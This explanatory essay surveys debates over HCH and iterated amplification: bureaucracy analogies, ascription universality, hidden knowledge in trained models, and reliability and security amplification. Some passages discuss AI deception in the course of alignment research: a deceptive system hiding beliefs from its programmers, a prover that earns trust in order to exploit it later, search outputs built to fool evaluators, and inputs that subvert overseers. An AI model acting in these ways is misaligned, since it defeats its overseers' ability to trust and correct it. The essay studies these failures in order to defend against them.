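Another reader suggested that ordinary companies fall between understanding and blind rule-following. A company's executives don't know every detail, but they have a fair idea of the overall plan, and the results are usually only moderately bad. An HCH tree might work like this if the people in its upper levels understood the plan and only the details were things they didn't understand, but they have no more time than anyone else in the tree.

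### One person thinking for a very long time

Supporters of HCH often compare it to one person who can think for as long as she likes. One of them gives the example of choosing where to buy a house. The buyer has hundreds of cities to choose from, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety and price. A very patient buyer would examine them all in turn. With many copies of herself, she could have each copy assess one feature of one neighbourhood. Other copies would combine the reports on each neighbourhood, and a knock-out tournament between neighbourhoods would find the best.

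With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 30 features for each neighbourhood, there are 180,000 small jobs. The example is convincing because a copy can do any of these jobs with what she already knows, and the safety of one neighbourhood has little to do with house prices in another. But it assumes that the problem can be split up, which is what supporters need to show.

In reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that amplification works no better than letting the person think for arbitrarily long. He doesn't think this is a strong objection, because he believes that people will eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face, even if they have only short periods to think.

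Yudkowsky questions this with the example of a neural network that plays Go and chooses a slightly better move if it runs for longer. A developer could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, let the second network run on from there, and repeat the process. If the original network stops improving after a while, so will every network built on it, because no outside result shows whether the moves are getting better. HCH likewise depends on a person being able to become very wise by thinking, with only her own judgment to correct her.

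A person with unlimited time and paper could act out the whole tree by playing one copy after another, although over the years she might stop answering as a fresh copy would. The tree can act out the person only if the copies can write down everything that changes in her as she learns. After 400 days of physics, she sees at a glance which approaches are hopeless but would struggle to explain how, while each copy in the tree is still on its first day. The random function is an extreme case of this difference between the tree and the person, because the longer-lived Hugh can give answers that the tree has no way to get.

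In other ways, a tree of short-lived people may be better than one long-lived thinker. Its copies don't get tired or become attached to a theory they have defended for decades. Someone who thought alone for 10,000 years might end up with values that her younger self would find repellent, so the long-lived thinker isn't necessarily a safe standard either.

One supporter says the comparison doesn't need to be literally true, as long as a large team of non-expert copies can be as capable as an expert. This seems a better way to put the claim, because it is much closer to what performance competitiveness requires and doesn't suggest that the tree resembles one long train of thought.

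### HCH as a bureaucracy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls HCH the infinite bureaucracy and argues that existing organisations already show how badly such a large team would do. He says that most people in real bureaucracies want to help, but that bureaucracies are incompetent anyway because good coordination is scarce. It is hard to hand over part of a problem so that someone who doesn't know the rest will do the right thing. His attack is deliberately one-sided, and he says his considered view is more favourable.

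Most of Wentworth's examples involve only two people. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows how to write one. He would expect an owner who was also an expert on contracts to write a much better one than the pair could. He has seen the same problem with product designers and programmers, and with home buyers and well-meaning mortgage salesmen. People could make a lot of money by solving this problem, and they have had centuries to try.

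Wentworth accepts that some work splits well, and gives assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But HCH must split a problem repeatedly into smaller parts. A large problem such as AI alignment would produce a great many subproblems, and a single one that people can't split may ruin the result. He also cites an experiment in which programmers took turns working on a problem for a few minutes each, with poor results.

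Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but a reader with experience of hardware projects said they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their knowledge overlaps heavily. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and a person who knows only about lasers won't think of it. The reader was sure that replacing the ten people with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

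#### What copies can do that employees can't

Wei Dai, who is also sceptical of HCH, thought that Wentworth relied too much on real organisations, whose members have different interests, whereas copies of one person share the same ones. Economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to conflicts of interest, and Wei Dai argued that their models would predict little waste if everyone wanted the same thing. Employees are also expensive, while HCH can have any number of coordinators.

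Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people did mostly want the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house during the Covid pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other to be honest about their risks but spent hours every week negotiating rules. They saved most of that time by letting everyone do as they wished and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The price helped because nobody knew how much an outing mattered to someone else. Copies of one person who have read different reports would have a similar problem, though Wei Dai noted that they would have free labour to put into solving it.

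Shah argued that using copies also makes it easier to establish an elaborate procedure. A company has to train every employee to follow one, but in amplification a single model fills every position, so the developer has to establish the procedure only once, however large the tree is. Although Shah had correctly predicted that the programmers would do badly, he expected a team of copies of himself to do far better than he could alone if they had time to practise working together. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures and added that if so much depends on them, they should be a central part of the proposal and people should be testing them now.

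After 100 rounds of training in which each copy asks two questions, the model approximates a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ people. Shah thought a tree that large could use strategies that no human organisation could attempt. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he saw no reason to expect that trend to reverse at enormous sizes.

#### Spending nearly everything on checking

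Another commenter argued that HCH could devote more than 99% of its effort to avoiding mistakes, which no real bureaucracy can do. In the tree of 1.1 billion people, the remaining 1% would still be 30,000 years of work on the problem itself.

The top copy could pass the question on without splitting it, to something like a scientific community where many teams try different approaches, others criticise them, and others summarise the results that survive criticism. If a copy wasn't sure what a question meant, she could follow a pointer to its context. H could also be a hand-picked team with good tools instead of one person. The commenter thought that such elaborate structures would be harder to use for a developer training a real model.

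Wentworth didn't think more effort would be enough, because the person at the top can't delegate everything. If she can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake, she probably can't tell who is good at spotting fakes either. Her typed question may also fail to express what she wants. Software developers often solve the wrong problem even after a full explanation from their boss. And if the people in the tree overlook an important question, she won't notice the gap in their answer unless she already knows what to look for.

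The commenter was fairly confident that a good team with access to HCH would find the necessary safeguards within a couple of weeks. Wentworth replied that if the team couldn't work out beforehand what it needed to do, it wouldn't learn that from HCH.

How much this matters depends on whether the top copy can test what she receives. If she receives a training method or a formal proof, a computer can check it for her. For a textbook or a transit system, she has to rely on other copies' reports, and more checking gives her more reports to evaluate in the same day. Someone with ten years could learn the subject and judge the reports for herself.

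## Can HCH match insight and the hidden knowledge of trained models?

A human expert can at least try to explain what she knows, but a trained model may be unable to, and there may be nobody else to ask. Suppose a rival developer trains a network on a hundred million sentences in English and in a language that no copy of H speaks. Training adjusts the network's weights until it translates well, but doesn't have to produce a grammar or a dictionary, so the only record of what the network has learned may be a very long list of numbers.

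Copies of H with pointers to the same sentences could study them too. In 2021, Christiano looked back at translation as an early worry about amplification. He said that the copies' intermediate results, such as a summary of each half of the data, may be too large for the trained model to memorise and may take too much computation to work out again for each question. The model can't go back through all the sentences each time, as an unlimited HCH could.

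The rival's training searches for whatever predicts well, whether or not a person could follow it. Hubinger therefore ties performance competitiveness to whether HCH is "sufficiently universal" to solve the hard problems people care about. A universal system knows and can state whatever any comparably complex computation can be said to know. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) proposes a definition of this property. He calls it ascription universality, partly to save a better name for a better definition.

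### What a program can be said to know

We can easily find out what HCH believes by asking it. If we ask whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, and it answers "probably", we count that as its belief. This method wouldn't work on someone who lies or who speaks only Spanish, but it captures the beliefs that HCH can use to help us.

An arbitrary program C may not answer questions at all. Christiano allows several ways of ascribing beliefs to it:

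- We can put questions to C in some code and treat its outputs as answers.
- We can suppose that C is pursuing a goal and ask which beliefs would make its choices sensible. A chess program's moves might suggest that it believes a pawn is worth three tempi (turns).
- We can ask how C's output depends on the facts. If C outputs 1 for 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, then C knows that it is prime.

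The last method is hard to define, since 113,327 is prime and couldn't have been otherwise. Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make it precise. He requires HCH to compete with the beliefs that any reasonable method gives, rather than trying to decide which method finds a program's real beliefs. "Reasonable" means roughly that the method doesn't do the hard reasoning itself. Including silly methods doesn't make the requirement harder to meet. For example, a method could attribute religious opinions to an adding machine, but HCH would have no trouble matching them because no work went into making them accurate.

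### When one set of beliefs dominates another

Being better informed can't mean being closer to the truth on every question. Suppose a die has landed on 2. Someone who learns only that the number is even knows more than before, but her probability for a 6 rises from one in six to one in three, which is further from the truth.

Christiano instead compares two sets of beliefs from the point of view of a third. Write 𝔼 for our own expectations, and 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for the two sets we are comparing. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼², as we see it, if for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ

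𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Whatever we learn about the two sets of beliefs, our best estimate of X equals our best guess at the first set's estimate of X.

Let 𝔼¹ be HCH's beliefs and 𝔼² those of a rival's model, and let X be 1 if a certain bridge will stand for 50 years and 0 if it won't. If we learn that HCH puts the chance at 90% and the rival at 40%, our own estimate has to be 90%. Nothing else we find out about the rival's beliefs may move us from that figure. This can only be right if HCH has already taken account of everything useful that the rival knows. (A "nice" property is roughly one that we can check by looking at finitely many of the estimates. The restriction is meant to avoid paradoxes when X is itself about what 𝔼¹ or 𝔼² believes.)

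The formula also requires us to trust HCH over ourselves, so HCH must know everything we know. A reader objected that this asks too much and suggested a weaker condition, but Christiano found a counterexample to that too. In a version of it, we know that a parcel is going to Oslo, while HCH knows only that it is equally likely to be going to Oslo or Lima. HCH forecasts 5 degrees in Oslo and 25 in Lima, so its expected temperature on arrival is 15. Once we hear both forecasts, we can improve on HCH's answer by saying 5.

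So a tree of copies of Alice isn't universal for someone who knows things that Alice doesn't. A tree of Hughs limited to short messages isn't universal even for Hugh if he can draw on some of his knowledge only when reading longer ones. To defend such a tree, supporters would have to judge it from the standpoint of someone who knows less, then explain why that standpoint is good enough for the rest of us. Christiano thinks this is probably all right, but admits it risks begging the question.

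Dominance also depends on what we trust, and we could trust HCH when it is wrong. Christiano accepts this. If a rival's program designs a computer with a hidden backdoor and has information that the backdoor will work, a universal HCH has that information too. The program might still beat HCH by relying on a seemingly foolish assumption that turned out to be true, but we would have no reason to expect that in advance.

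### A different HCH for each program

No single system can dominate every program, because there is always a larger program that knows more. Christiano therefore defines universality for a family of systems, written A[C], with one member for each program C. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, the beliefs that A[C] states dominate all the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C. He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, just as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine with only a modest slowdown.

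In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and Christiano assumes that some part of A[C] can search perfectly. His candidates are a debate between perfect debaters, max-HCH with perfect optimisation, and HCH with the best possible advice. In the last of these, people in one HCH tree score every possible advice string a for a question Q, and people in another tree answer Q using the string with the highest score:

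A[C](Q) = Answer(Q, a*), where a* is the a that maximises Info(a, Q)

The practical version replaces the perfect search with a real one and lets A[C] examine C for hints. For example, if C trains a neural network, the copies of H might use interpretability tools, which help people understand a network's internal workings, and relate what they find to individual training examples.

All three idealised candidates include a search that finds the right hint however well hidden it is, no matter how much computation that takes. Plain HCH is not one of them, and people in an ordinary tree would have to search for the hint themselves. Christiano doubts that any of the practical candidates is universal without some further mechanism.

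### Rebuilding a trained model's reasons

In most of Christiano's test cases, C searches through programs until it finds one, f, that correctly predicts the answers to a set of old questions, and then uses f on new questions. The copies of H can see the old questions and answers, and they have to arrive at whatever knowledge f contains, for reasons that we would accept.

#### Deduction

In the easiest case, f works by deduction from a few axioms. For example, it might predict how poker hands turn out from the rules and the axiom that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The copies can follow the deductions, check how well the axioms account for past hands, and use Bayes' rule to work out how much this record should change their confidence.

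Suppose the twitch axiom implies an 80% chance of being right about each hand, and without it the chance is 50%. In 60 hands it is right 48 times. That record is

(0.8 / 0.5)⁴⁸ × (0.2 / 0.5)¹² ≈ 105,000

times more likely if the axiom is true. A copy who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the axiom should finish at about 105 to 1 in favour. She can then use it to make the same deductions about new hands that f makes. HCH does well here because f already reasons in a way that people can write down.

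#### Physical models

Alternatively, f might simulate a physical situation with a model of how matter moves and read off the result. The copies can test this model against the old questions, as they tested the axioms. But the simulation may contain far more knowledge than f reads off. If f simulates every atom in a room that contains Alice and Bob, a reasonable method might ascribe many beliefs about Alice and Bob to C, while HCH has only the positions of the atoms.

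To say anything about Alice, the copies need what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, such as the claim that a certain cluster of atoms is her hand. They can test such a hypothesis by using it to check the simulation against known facts about people. Christiano hopes that finding one isn't much harder than finding the physics, because physics good enough to explain facts about people must already encode part of the connection. That seems plausible for a room with two people in it, but he doesn't estimate how much work the search would take.

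#### Alien reasoning

Christiano's hardest example is a forecasting program, f, that fills in a table of numbers. Row i and column i stand for the same yes-or-no claim about the world, but no label shows which claim it is. The entry in row i and column j acts as the probability that claims i and j are both true. The entries must obey certain rules. For instance, if i and j together imply k, then "i and j" can't be more probable than "i and k". Many tables obey all the rules, and f picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from the whole table. It then takes its forecast from the table's corner.

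Suppose f predicts well whether the stock market will rise. A copy of H can confirm this from f's record without understanding its method. But the other entries may contain good information about things such as inflation or a coming strike, and HCH must work out what each row means before it can use any of that information.

A mathematician might be able to argue that tables with large determinants tend to be accurate. Christiano doesn't want HCH to depend on that argument. Finding it could be much harder than finding f, a version that people can follow could be much longer than f, and other methods that work may have no such argument behind them. He wants the copies to infer what the table means from its success. For any proposed reading of the rows, they can compare two explanations:

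- When you read the table this way, the method happens to make good predictions.
- When you read the table this way, the real world tends to match tables with large determinants.

The second explanation accounts for both the predictions and the fact that the table's rules fit what we know about the claims. If it is simpler than two separate explanations, a careful Bayesian will prefer it and begin to trust the other entries.

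Christiano calls this discussion "pretty speculative", partly because he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies to such a case. Bayes' rule also ranks only the readings that somebody has proposed. With 1,000 rows and 1,000 candidate claims, there are more than 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways to pair them up, so the copies would need a good idea of which pairings to consider.

#### Programs that design programs

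Finally, f might use reasoning to design a new method, g, and switch to it with hardly any testing. Bayes' rule helps little here because g has no track record. But programmers often trust new code because they understand why it should work, and f may have similar grounds for trusting g. If HCH dominates f, it knows those grounds too, so it can start on g knowing everything that f knew. Christiano is tentatively optimistic about this case and worries much more about opaque methods that "just work".

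### Ramanujan and the house numbers

Flashes of insight, which Hubinger mentions as a possible stumbling block, are a human example of a method that just works. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (Zhu, 2019) raises the problem using the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results and credited his family goddess for his ability.

Zhu quotes a story in which a friend read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task was to find n and a house x such that the house numbers to the left of x have the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

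The steps he skipped are fairly short. The two totals are equal when

x² = n(n + 1) / 2

which one can rewrite as

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, and mathematicians have long known that its solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2, which is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Cutting it off after each step gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with the first, gives a solution. For 577/408, 2n + 1 is 577 and 2x is 408, so there are 288 houses and x is 204.

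HCH could solve the puzzle without any of this. The top copy could assign each of the 451 possible values of n to a different helper, and only the one with 288 would report success. To get the general solution, she could also ask for the answers on shorter streets. The values of x are 1, 6, 35 and 204, and each after the second is six times the previous value minus the value before that. A copy who spotted the pattern could ask others to prove it.

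A mathematically trained reader of Zhu's post doubted that the story shows anything mysterious, because Ramanujan had spent a huge amount of time on continued fractions and an experienced mathematician might well see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute. The reader also pointed out that Ramanujan's famous remark from his hospital bed, that 1729 is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways, was something he had written in a notebook years earlier. If the reader is right, explicit steps can reproduce at least some flashes of insight. But those insights would also depend on long practice, which no copy in HCH has time for.

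#### Using an intuition without having it

Zhu accepts that explicit reasoning can check Ramanujan's results, since other mathematicians have proved nearly all of them, but he doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. If HCH is universal, though, it should dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did.

In a related discussion, Christiano replied that a universal reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. Suppose the copies have proved 990 of the prover's 1,000 conjectures and refuted the other ten. They can then be about 99% confident in its next conjecture without knowing how the prover came up with it. HCH has to do more only when the intuition also implies things that nobody can check.

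A sceptic pointed out that the prover's record fits another hypothesis equally well: the prover is right only in cases that people can check. The sceptic suggested that this hypothesis might keep a probability of almost one half. Christiano asked where this figure came from. He thought the record could support trusting the prover on unchecked claims as long as "it outputs true statements" began as the more probable hypothesis. He was mainly concerned about a prover that earns people's trust in order to exploit it later. HCH dominates such a prover only by discovering this plan, which the prover's outputs don't reveal.

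This deals with Zhu's worry as long as HCH can consult the prover. It doesn't show that the copies could have made the conjectures themselves, which they would have to do if the rival kept its prover secret.

### Searching for ideas instead of having them

Christiano has suggested that the copies could replace insight with search, by trying a huge number of proposals, perhaps drawn from what a person might suggest, and keeping the best. If Hugh has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right idea in an hour, then about 1,100 copies in a tree of 1.1 billion will find it, but someone then has to recognise it.

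If Hugh would never have the idea, his copies have to try every message, as they could when looking for a formal proof. There are about 10¹⁴⁸ messages of 100 characters in a 30-character alphabet. One critic argued that such a search takes so much computation that amplification wouldn't work at all in practice for questions that need creative insight. The copies could instead search only where human rules of thumb point, but the critic feared that amplification would then lose to AI that isn't limited to those rules.

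Christiano answers complaints about speed by saying that nobody ever runs the tree. A search that adds one character per level needs only 100 levels, and so about 100 rounds of training. Christiano expects the model's ability to learn new things to be the main limit on how fast these rounds go. This is a fair defense of HCH, but it moves the problem to the model. After enough rounds, the model must look at the first few characters of a proposal and report the best way to finish it, without trying the possibilities. It won't learn to do this if no shortcut exists.

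Christiano accepts that such a search could also turn up something that fools the evaluators, as Yudkowsky warned. Suppose one proposal in a trillion is a real solution and one in a billion is worthless but would be accepted by the evaluators. A search through a trillion proposals then turns up about one solution and 1,000 fakes. A longer search finds both in the same proportion, so only better evaluation helps.

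Christiano notes that the group that evaluates a proposal can be much larger than the one that produced it. He thinks the important question is whether people can divide up the evaluation safely. In mathematics they don't need to, because a computer can check the proof. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that a system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence has proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem open since 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system, which runs a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. Anyone who trusts Lean can use the result without knowing how the system found the proof.

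### How much larger must the tree be?

A finite HCH tree has a budget, the total number of human steps it may use. In one of the essays that apply universality, Christiano assumes that HCH needs only a constant k times the budget to dominate a computation that it needs to simulate it. If k is 10, a tree with 11 billion steps would have all the knowledge contained in any computation that a tree with 1.1 billion steps could simulate.

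In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, he describes his aims more cautiously. He hopes to show that max-HCH with budget kn dominates max-HCH with budget n, and that HCH with advice and budget kn dominates HCH with budget n and no advice. In both cases, the larger system has help from a search.

A commenter on Zhu's post saw no reason why understanding a computation should take only a constant factor more work than running it. The copies might have to untangle convoluted algorithms and develop new theories to explain why those algorithms work. For example, to understand a prover like Ramanujan, they might first need a good theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The commenter thought the work could easily grow faster than linearly in N, or even faster than any polynomial.

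How bad this would be depends on whether the number of steps grows as N² or 2ᴺ. If it grew as N², 1.1 billion steps would become about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. If each copy does one step and asks ten questions, that takes 19 levels instead of ten, or nine more rounds of perfect training. A developer might be able to accept that, if the learner could keep up. If it grew as 2ᴺ, HCH would need hundreds of millions of extra levels.

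The same commenter argued that if the people overseeing the training understand everything a model is doing, and training adjusts the model in small steps, they are in effect programming it by hand. The commenter expected that programmers with ordinary tools could do this more efficiently, and thought neither group was likely to keep up with developers who train models they don't understand.

Christiano replied that HCH only has to know the facts the model has learned, which requires less than fully understanding how the model works. His example was linear regression, the standard way of fitting a straight line to data. The fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet fitting it is much easier than designing it by hand. This shows that people can sometimes know everything a trained model has learned with little effort. But a network with billions of weights is far more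 complex than a fitted line, and Christiano has offered no proof that k stays constant.

Another reader proposed a fallback in which HCH rejects any computation it can't understand within kN steps. That might help keep harmful computations out, but it would not make HCH more capable, since rivals could still use the computations HCH rejects.

### Why the training run counts too

The finished model may be the wrong thing to compare HCH with. Hubinger (2019), in *nuances with ascription universality*, imagines an AI system that is trying to deceive its programmers and whose hidden reasoning contains beliefs it doesn't state. If the system were replaced with a table listing what it would have done for every possible input, the table would take the same deceptive actions without any reasoning inside it. Someone who looked for beliefs only in the table's internal workings would find nothing hidden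 and might conclude that it was safe.

Hubinger thinks distillation could produce something similar to an enormous table, though nobody expects a real AI to be one. A powerful amplified system might do the thinking and leave only the results in the new model's weights. He concludes that a definition of universality should also cover the beliefs of whatever helped to create the model. Christiano agreed, replying that the table itself is easy to dominate but the training process behind it may be hard to dominate, so researchers should care about the training process.

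This changes the meaning of N. A translation model might answer in a second after months of training on thousands of chips. To dominate the model's training, HCH needs a budget based on the computation used during those months.

Cryptography provides another reason to look at the training. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano used to work, notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no observer with polynomial time could learn more from its code than from watching its inputs and outputs. If the copies of H received a network scrambled this way, interpretability tools wouldn't help them, and neither would a budget only k times larger than the network's own. An HCH with exponential time could break the scrambling, but the assumption about kN was supposed to make exponential time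 unnecessary.

ARC's plan is to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights. This fits quite well with Christiano's definition of dominance. Two programs can give the same estimate, one by doing a lot of work and the other because somebody typed the number in, and we may trust only the first. So if a scrambled network deserves our trust, it is because of the work that produced it. The human copies in HCH may be able to follow that work even if they can't read the finished network.

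### Formal work since 2019

No one has proved that HCH is ascription universal, and the definition still depends on the undefined word "reasonable". Christiano later turned to a related problem that doesn't involve people. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from the arguments it is given, even if they fall short of a proof.

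Their running example is the sum of 20 digits, the sixth after the decimal point in each of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Proofs for all 20 digits bring it to 78, the correct sum.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set taken from Π. They want

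G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

so that an estimator that has seen only a few of the arguments, asked what it would say after seeing all of them, gives its present estimate. In the example, before seeing any proof it should expect to say 90 after the first one. This closely resembles the formula for dominance, in which our estimate also has to equal our guess at what a better-informed estimate will be. But here the arguments are formal objects, and there is no need to decide what a program believes.

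Even this cleaner problem has turned out to be hard. An estimator could satisfy the equation trivially by using a special rule for questions about its own estimates, so the researchers also tried requiring its errors to average out over many examples. They showed that computing a linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard for one fairly simple task, estimating the average product of several related random quantities. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, which researchers generally believe no efficient algorithm can do. The result shows that reasonable-sounding demands on an estimator can take a huge amount of computation to meet, though it doesn't refute the assumption about kN.

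There has been more progress with neural networks. ARC now has an algorithm that reads the weights of a simple network and estimates its average output on random inputs, using less computation than running the network on a sample of them. The guarantee holds on average over random settings of the weights. But training makes weights far from random, and the hidden knowledge of a rival's model lies in that difference. According to the 2026 account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in finding and using such structure.

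## Does a larger tree stay accurate and faithful to its humans?

An HCH tree might contain all the knowledge that a hard question calls for and still get the answer wrong, because more people make more mistakes. Suppose each copy of H replies correctly 99 times in 100, and the answer at the top depends on 1,000 replies that must all be right. The chance that they are is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. A larger tree can attempt harder questions, but it also has more places to go wrong. To say that HCH can solve a problem therefore means little without some idea of how often its copies err.

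Some tasks can tolerate more errors. If a house were chosen using 180,000 small reports, the same error rate would make 1,800 of them wrong, but most of those would concern neighbourhoods the buyer was never going to pick. In contrast, one wrong step can invalidate a proof, and one wrong cell in a simulated computer can spoil every later cell that depends on it.

### Taking a vote

Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by repeating the work. If three copies answer each question and the majority decides, the group goes wrong only when at least two of them do. For a yes-or-no question, if each copy errs independently with probability ε, this happens with probability

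3ε² − 2ε³

When ε is 1%, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of 1,000 correct replies rises to 74%. With five copies per question, that chance is 99%.

But copies of one person don't err independently. They went to the same schools, believe the same false things and misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. If Hugh has the wrong idea about how cities pay interest on their debts, so does everyone he consults. The table shows how these shared errors affect the chance of getting all 1,000 replies right. Each copy is still wrong 1% of the time, but some of the errors now come from questions that mislead every copy.

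| Copies per question | All errors independent | One error in ten shared | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 99% | 37% | 0.7% |

More voting hardly helps once shared errors dominate. If one error in ten is shared, even a million copies per question would leave the chance at 37%. Voting also makes answers worse on questions that most copies get wrong. If each copy has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

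H can make the copies' errors less alike by wording a question in several ways, or by telling one copy to look for reasons the obvious answer is false. This is harder in training, where the model M replaces the copies, because M's answers all come from the same weights. If M always gives the same reply to the same question, asking it three times adds no information.

### Reliability amplification

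Reliability amplification is Christiano's term for the problem of building a more dependable group out of members who are usually dependable. The failures he has in mind go beyond arithmetic slips. In his example, on one day in every million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A tree of 1.1 billion Christianos, each working for a day, would contain about 1,100 who felt it. If three of them handled each question instead of one, and the urge struck independently, the chance that two of the three felt it would be about three in a trillion. The chance that the whole tree contained such a group would be one in 300.

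Without some step like this, each round of amplification makes the answers less reliable. Suppose H needs ten correct replies for each answer and always combines them properly. If M starts with an error rate of 1%, the answers are wrong 9.6% of the time after one round, 63% after two and almost always after three. If M started with one error in a billion, the error rate would still reach 63% after nine rounds.

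Now suppose three copies answer every subquestion, each with her own helpers, and vote before anyone uses the result. Voting turns an error rate of ε into about 3ε², and combining ten replies then makes errors about ten times as common, so a full round turns ε into about 30ε². Starting from 1%, the rate falls to 0.3%, then 0.03%, then 0.0002%. Starting from 5%, it climbs to 7%, 13% and 39%. The rate falls only if it starts below about 3.5%. Christiano argues more generally that if amplification multiplies errors by a constant and voting cuts them more than proportionally, a system that starts with a low enough error rate can become more capable and more reliable at once.

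Voting at every level would increase the number of people in a ten-level tree from 1.1 billion to about 61 trillion. In training, though, each question needs only three people and 30 calls to M.

#### When good answers differ

Voting is much harder on open-ended questions, because three sensible people asked to design a transit system may propose three different ones. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy choosing among them at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no procedure can bring the error rate below 1%.

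He suggests having three copies talk for a while and each propose an action. Each then marks every proposal she approves of, and the group chooses at random among the proposals with the most approval. If one of the three is working against the others, a purely random choice would pick her proposal a third of the time. There is about a 3ε chance that the group includes such a member, so this would leave the error rate unchanged at ε. Any ability to spot the bad proposal brings the rate down, and the group can repeat the procedure.

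When a plan involves many decisions, a group of three copies can end up relying on one member for every later step. For example, each copy's proposal for a city's first new railway line may depend on her own idea of the finished network. If the group picks one proposal and that copy later fails, the others don't know how to continue. To keep the benefit of having three members, they must first agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

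Discussion takes up part of each copy's hour, so greater reliability costs some ability. Christiano states the condition for a net gain as

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

where a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ of ability and multiplies errors by R′, while a round of reliability amplification costs Δ of ability and divides errors by R. For example, if the former makes errors ten times as common and the latter cuts them to a third, the system needs just over two rounds of the latter for each round of the former. This pays off only if those two rounds cost less ability than the system has just gained. Christiano thinks the condition may well hold, but he isn't sure.

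The scheme also needs members of roughly equal ability, since a malicious superintelligence could easily sway two well-meaning humans. Copies of one person meet this requirement, but a group that includes both people and a much cleverer M might not.

Max-HCH, in which M maximises H's rating instead of copying her, gets some of this protection without voting. If H's rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, goes wrong at random 1% of the time, an output's average rating changes by at most 0.01, so maximising the rating still steers M away from terrible outputs. This doesn't protect against outputs that reliably fool H, because they get a high rating every time.

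### Security amplification

Christiano uses "attack" to mean an input that makes a person stop behaving cooperatively. An attack may be a threat, a trick, a fault in the software that H uses or a clever argument for sabotaging the project. If such an argument persuades H, it will also persuade ten copies of H who are shown it. Security amplification is the problem of combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an attack rather than by how many exist, because an attack that would take longer than the age of the universe to find is unlikely to matter.

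He proposes that no copy should see the whole input. Suppose, in his example, that H fails whenever she reads the words "not playing solitaire". No copy knows this, so the tree can't simply delete them. One copy receives a pointer to a sentence and finds out that the sentence is a list of words. Other copies each look at one word and answer questions about it. Another copy works out that the sentence says some person lacks some property, with pointers in place of both the person and the property. The tree can then use the sentence even though no copy has read the whole phrase.

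A copy might still write the phrase by accident, so Christiano would have the copies vary their wording at random. An attacker would then have to create a situation in which the copies were likely to write the phrase despite this variation, which seems much harder than sending it to them. If the fatal phrase were as common as "one more", he would reject that person as too insecure a starting point.

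#### Are small questions safer?

The argument for this method relies on a measure of a question's complexity. Let µ(Q) be the probability that Christiano would come up with question Q if he chose one at random by any non-malicious method. The complexity of Q is −log µ(Q), so less likely questions are more complex. Suppose H can split every question above some level of complexity into simpler ones, and the simplest attack on H is above that level. Then a group of copies of H can break down an input that would have corrupted any one of them. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

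Half the time, Christiano's random choice consists of imagining some question and taking one of its subquestions. "When did [a] happen?" could come up while someone was asking whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has N subquestions and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the questions that could have led to Q′, then

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

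With 16 subquestions per question, Q′ is simpler than its parents if more than 32 equally likely parents could have produced it. Q′ must therefore leave out roughly five bits of information about which parent produced it. Christiano is sure that this isn't the right definition of complexity and hopes somebody will find a better one.

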